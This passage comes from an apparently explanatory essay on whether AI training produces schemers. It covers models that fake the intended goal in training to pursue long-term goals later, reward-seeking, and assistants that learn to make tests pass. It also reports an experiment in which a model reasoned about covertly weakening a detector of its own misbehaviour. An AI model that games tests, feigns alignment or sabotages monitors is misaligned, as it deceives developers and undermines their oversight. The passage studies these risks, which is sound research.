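2. Gradient descent improves both the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world. Before the proxies are perfect, the model learns that it is in training and what training rewards.
3. The model now knows more about how to earn reward than its proxies make use of, so any change that connects this knowledge to its actions will improve its performance.
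4. Gradient descent makes a proxy long-term. A model that wants gold coins for all time, and understands its training, has a reason to do whatever training rewards until it is free to collect coins.
5. The content of the goal no longer affects reward, so training stops correcting it. Hubinger describes the goal as crystallised.

Hubinger thinks scheming is more likely than the alternatives. The intended goal would be built in only if the model's proxies became perfect before it learned about its training, but on hard tasks most of the early improvement comes from understanding the world. A model could instead learn to aim at what the developers want, but that takes many corrections. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but it has to learn a better rule if it hatches in front of a person. Similarly, a model with a slightly wrong idea of whose wishes to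 follow loses reward until training corrects it, whereas a schemer adjusts as soon as it finds out what training rewards.

A reward-seeker would adjust just as quickly and wouldn't need a long-term goal. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, points out that Hubinger's categories leave out reward-seekers. Carlsmith also doesn't see why gradient descent couldn't go straight to a non-scheming goal that earns full reward. Hubinger did briefly consider models that care about reward itself, but thought them unlikely because reward is complicated to specify in terms of the model's surroundings. This reason is less persuasive for a language model that has read a lot about graders.

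Hubinger's "current best guess" in the talk was that gradient descent leads to scheming by default, whether or not training is strongly path-dependent. He gave no probability, leaned slightly towards weak path dependence, and described his account as a simplified story about what will in practice be a mess.

### Understanding the intended goal first

Wheaton disputes Hubinger's order of events. A schemer must have goals, care about what happens beyond the current episode (one attempt at a training task), understand the intended goal, and have situational awareness. Situational awareness means that the model knows it is in training and how its actions affect the changes training makes to it. Wheaton argues that a model will probably understand the intended goal well before it has long-term goals, because pretraining teaches it what following instructions and behaving ethically involve. Gradient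 descent can then attach the model's motivation to this existing concept, so it doesn't have to build a proxy.

Even if a model learns a proxy goal, training can correct it while the goal is still short-term. A model whose goal is to get gold coins only in the current episode has no reason to hide that goal. It acts on the proxy, loses reward on tasks where the proxy and the intended goal differ, and is shifted by training towards the intended goal. The argument for scheming also requires such tasks, because a model whose proxy always earned full reward would gain nothing by pretending to have the intended goal.

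Nor is it clear how gradient descent would lengthen a goal in small steps. Suppose that satisfying the trainers costs the model one coin per episode, that 1,000 episodes of training remain, and that afterwards it could collect a million coins if its goal survived. For every episode it has to wait, it multiplies the value of a coin by $\gamma$, a number below 1. Pretending is worthwhile if

$$10^6\,\gamma^{1000} > 1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{999} = \frac{1-\gamma^{1000}}{1-\gamma}$$

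which requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.991. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 wouldn't make the model any more willing to pretend, so training would have nothing to reward. Wheaton adds that a slightly longer-term goal would distract the model from the current task and lower its reward. This seems a strong objection to the idea that training lengthens goals *because* scheming pays. It doesn't rule out that goals become long-term for another reason, such as practice on long projects.

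Wheaton also argues, less convincingly, that the gradient should favour neither situational awareness nor a long-term goal, because each helps a model scheme only if the model has the other. The two weights in Saxe and colleagues' network depend on each other in the same way, but the network still learns because neither starts at exactly zero. A model may also learn about training simply because that helps it predict papers on machine learning.

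Wheaton puts the chance that scheming emerges by default in transformative AI at less than 1%, which looks too confident. The estimate depends on pretraining being very unlikely to produce situational awareness, and on accurate grading in the tasks meant to correct the proxy. If the tests are wrong, those tasks push the model away from the intended goal. The estimate also excludes models that pursue reward directly, which Wheaton treats as a separate danger.

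### Two routes to scheming

Carlsmith describes two ways the path of training could lead to a schemer. Both assume that the order in which training builds motivations has a lasting effect. If it didn't, training might first produce a schemer and then gradually turn it into a reward-seeker, which needs less reasoning, or first produce a reward-seeker and then gradually turn it into a schemer with a simpler goal.

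In one route to scheming, a model develops a long-term goal independently of any benefit from scheming, then begins to scheme when it understands its situation. Carlsmith thinks the claim that such a goal would form is one of the weaker parts of the story. Curiosity and a drive to gather resources may help on many tasks, but it doesn't follow that training rewards a model for pursuing them after the task is over. Before the model has situational awareness, it would also still act on these drives openly, so developers can set tasks that penalise them.

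That defence could fail if the developers don't think of the relevant goal or don't notice when situational awareness arrives. A long-term goal could also form afterwards, for example when a model reflects on its goals. Developers may also give a model long-term goals on purpose. Carlsmith's example is a model that refuses to help with a bomb even if the bomb wouldn't go off for decades.

In the other route, the model comes to understand training while its goal still earns less than full reward, and gradient descent then moves it to the nearest goal that earns the maximum. The nearest goal is the one gradient descent can reach most easily. So many long-term goals would motivate scheming that one of them may well be close to the goal the model already has.

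Carlsmith compares this to living near ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones. If all the locations are independent and equally likely to be close, the probability that the nearest is Chinese is 100/110, or about 91%. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant district, their number hardly matters. Scheming goals could be clustered in this way. If the model begins with a goal limited to the current episode, training would have to make that goal long-term to reach any of them, so if that change is difficult, all of them are difficult to reach.

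Goals that don't involve scheming also have an advantage, because earlier training has already pushed the model towards them. If a model trained to collect gold coins has learned to collect round gold things, narrowing that goal to coins may be easier than extending it to all future time. The advantage is larger if the model has no separate goal that training can swap, only entangled habits directed at the current episode. To produce a schemer, gradient descent would then have to redirect all of those habits and build the reasoning that connects a distant goal to present reward.

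Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of lengthening a goal in small steps is a relatively strong objection to this route, but he isn't confident that it holds in a network with so many parameters. He finds the two routes together "fairly worrying". Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance that a model performs well in training in substantial part to gain power later, assuming the model is coherently goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat more capable than a human. Wheaton's figure includes the chance that these conditions never arise, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

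### Simple goals, numerous goals and quick goals

Other arguments, about the implicit priors over motivations, are based on comparing finished models, so they apply even if the order of learning has no lasting effect.

One of Hubinger's arguments is that schemers can have simpler goals. All the candidate models need about the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify the goal. A built-in version of the intended goal must include everything the developers want, so it gets longer as their wishes become more complicated. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and work out the rest when it needs to. Hubinger measures this advantage in bits but doesn't claim to know its size. If it is 10 bits, schemers are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely, and an intervention worth 10 bits would cancel it.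 An advantage of 10,000 bits might require a completely different way of training.

According to the counting argument, scheming is likely because so many goals lead to it. In the general form given in *counting arguments in ai safety*, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we'll probably get an X.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict severe overfitting. Far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new examples than generalise, yet trained networks usually generalise. A possible answer is that networks generalise only because engineers have found methods that prevent overfitting, and nobody has yet found such methods for scheming. But these methods can't be the whole explanation, because Valle Pérez and colleagues found a strong bias towards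 simple functions in untrained networks with random weights.

The number of goals matters only in combination with how likely each one is. Suppose about a million ($2^{20}$) goals lead to scheming, each with a probability in proportion to $2^{-40}$, and only one goal leads to the intended behaviour, with a probability in proportion to $2^{-15}$. The odds are then

$$\frac{2^{20}\times 2^{-40}}{2^{-15}} = \frac{1}{32}$$

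so the single intended goal is 32 times as likely as all the others put together. These figures are invented, and different ones would favour scheming. Belrose and Pope are right that a count alone gives no probability. A more modest version of the argument, that there are enough scheming goals for training to reach one by some route, survives their criticism but doesn't say how worried to be.

Schemers have to do extra reasoning to connect a distant goal to present reward and to keep checking for a chance to act on that goal openly. This is a reason to think training would select against them. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, although both may be too small to matter.

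Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that this will prevent them, because a strong preference for speed makes models generalise badly. The evidence is that, among translation models of different sizes, the smallest ones that fitted the training data did worst on new text. This is weak support, since smaller models have fewer parameters as well as less computation, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Mallen notes in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that a schemer might also save time by relying on habits for ordinary tasks. A preference for speed could also favour a mixture of narrow drives over both schemers and reward-seekers.

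### Simple for a model that already has the concepts

A large gap remains between the experiments on networks and the claims about motivations. Hubinger illustrates inductive bias with a classifier that could tell shapes apart by colour or by outline and always uses colour. The example shows how a bias can decide between two rules that both work, but not which motivation it would favour. Spectral bias doesn't help either, because nobody has defined a frequency for "do what the user asked", let alone shown that it is lower than the frequency for "get high reward".

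Even description length, which does apply to goals, depends on which concepts the model already has. Carlsmith observes that schemers and non-schemers alike need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. A simpler goal therefore saves only some of the bits needed to specify which concept the model pursues. If a model has a million concepts and all are equally easy to point to, specifying one takes about 20 bits, whether it is "paperclips" or "what the user asked", even though a full definition of the latter would fill many pages.

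This removes most of the advantage that Hubinger attributes to schemers. Some may remain, because "what the user asked" could mean the user's exact words, their intention, or whatever they would approve of afterwards, and the model's goal has to specify the right one. On the other hand, a schemer's goal has to include the specification that it is long-term.

Training can probably form a motivation more easily from concepts the model uses often. Pretraining text is full of people making requests and other people carrying them out, but it also contains many ambitious liars, some of them fictional AI systems. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that developers can change which motivation a model learns most easily by changing its pretraining text.

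Researchers could measure this more directly by taking copies of one pretrained model, training each on tasks where only one motivation earns reward, and counting how many examples each copy needs, much as Marty and colleagues did for features of digits. That would work for following requests, passing tests and seeking reward. It would be harder for scheming, because a schemer earns reward through the same actions as a model with some other motivation.

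### Models that already know about training

In Hubinger's story, the model learns the proxy before it learns about training. Language models now begin reinforcement learning with much of that knowledge, because pretraining text includes research papers and descriptions of how developers test models. Hubinger noted in 2022 that language models already understood many facts about training but not that the facts applied to them. Carlsmith wrote a year later that a sufficiently capable pretrained model might be close to making that connection.

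Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that some models can now use what they know about training, at least in part. Mallen mentions that training Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on material close to the evaluations seems to have made it somewhat better at recognising evaluations. Højmark and colleagues' late checkpoint acted on its beliefs about its grader. Redwood Research reports signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking in current models. These findings are not evidence that models have one stable motivation.

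The change supports Wheaton's claim that a model understands the intended goal early, but undermines the assumption that situational awareness comes late. A model that gains situational awareness early is still kept from becoming a schemer by its lack of a long-term goal. But the change also leaves developers little or no time to correct a model's goals before the model could have a reason to hide them. Having that time was one of Carlsmith's main reasons for optimism.

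Reward-seeking can now drive some of the model's attempts from the first reinforcement-learning task, because the model no longer has to discover first that graders exist. Among equally rewarded motivations, the one that drives the most attempts at the start then has the advantage. Pretraining and instruction tuning largely determine which motivation that is. For a model that has just learned to be a helpful assistant, it may well be following instructions.

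Prior knowledge could also affect which reward a reward-seeker pursues. People usually refer to an AI system by its model name, as though all its copies were one individual. A model that learns to think of itself this way might seek reward for every copy, including future ones. It would then have a reason to sacrifice reward now to protect its motivation, which would make it a schemer in practice. In one experiment, researchers built a model to exploit scoring flaws, then asked it to write instructions for a detector of such behaviour. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector without being obvious, even though the detector wouldn't have affected its reward in that episode. Because this model was designed to misbehave, we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training has this result.

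### When nothing exercises the original goal

A schemer's distant goal might not last even if it forms first. Mallen explains that a schemer may never need to do anything in training except get reward. The part of the network that treats reward only as a means to something else then has no use and may weaken and disappear, leaving a reward-seeker. Redwood Research adds that a schemer could similarly lose its original reason for seeking post-training influence and come to want that influence for its own sake.

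Weight decay is one way this could happen, because it shrinks any weight that receives no other updates. At the higher of the two levels that Das and colleagues compared, such a weight would keep less than 1% of its original size. But a distant goal may share weights with abilities the model uses all the time, and those weights would persist. The goal would also stay in use if the model's reasoning involved it during each task. And reinforcement learning on a finished language model may involve far less weight decay than training an image classifier from scratch.

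Hubinger expects the opposite, although both accounts start from the fact that the content of a schemer's goal doesn't affect its reward. Hubinger thinks the goal will persist because no reward pushes it elsewhere, while Mallen thinks it will fade because no reward maintains it. Which is right depends on the other forces acting on the weights, and Hubinger makes an exception for regularisation, such as weight decay.

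The same process could weaken the intended motivation. If every test matches what the user asked for, the assistant never has to choose the user's request over a test. Whatever would lead it to make that choice also goes unused, and could fade until the assistant simply makes tests pass.

### Which premise decides for the coding assistant

Suppose the coding assistant has learned to follow instructions before its first coding task, and every test is correct. It then starts out doing what the user asked, which soon earns full reward and leaves almost no pressure to learn anything else.

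If 20 of the 1,000 tests are mistaken, the motivations no longer earn equal reward, and being learned first gives a motivation only a temporary advantage. How long the advantage lasts depends on how often the assistant happens to write code that satisfies a mistaken test. If it does so in 1% of attempts and makes 16 attempts per task, about three of the 20 tasks will produce a rewarded example in each pass through the data. If it does so in 0.01% of attempts, one such example will take about 30 passes to appear, and training may well end before then.

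| What the assistant ends up doing | Conditions that favour it | Premise that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Following the user's request | It follows instructions before reinforcement learning, and the grading is accurate | An early motivation removes the pressure for others |
| Making tests pass | Training uses one kind of grader throughout, so this drive never meets a task where it fails | The early motivation survives later training |
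| Seeking reward | Many graders make different mistakes, and the assistant can work out what each rewards | The motivations earn nearly equal reward, which is false here |
| Seeking later influence | A long-term goal forms before another motivation earns full reward, and stays in use | Motivations appear at different times, and the first one survives |

The assistant could become a schemer only if it came to care about something well beyond the current task while its other motivations were still failing often enough for training to keep changing them. Short coding exercises give it little reason to develop such a goal. It would have much more reason if it were trained to manage a software project for months and rewarded for how the project turned out.
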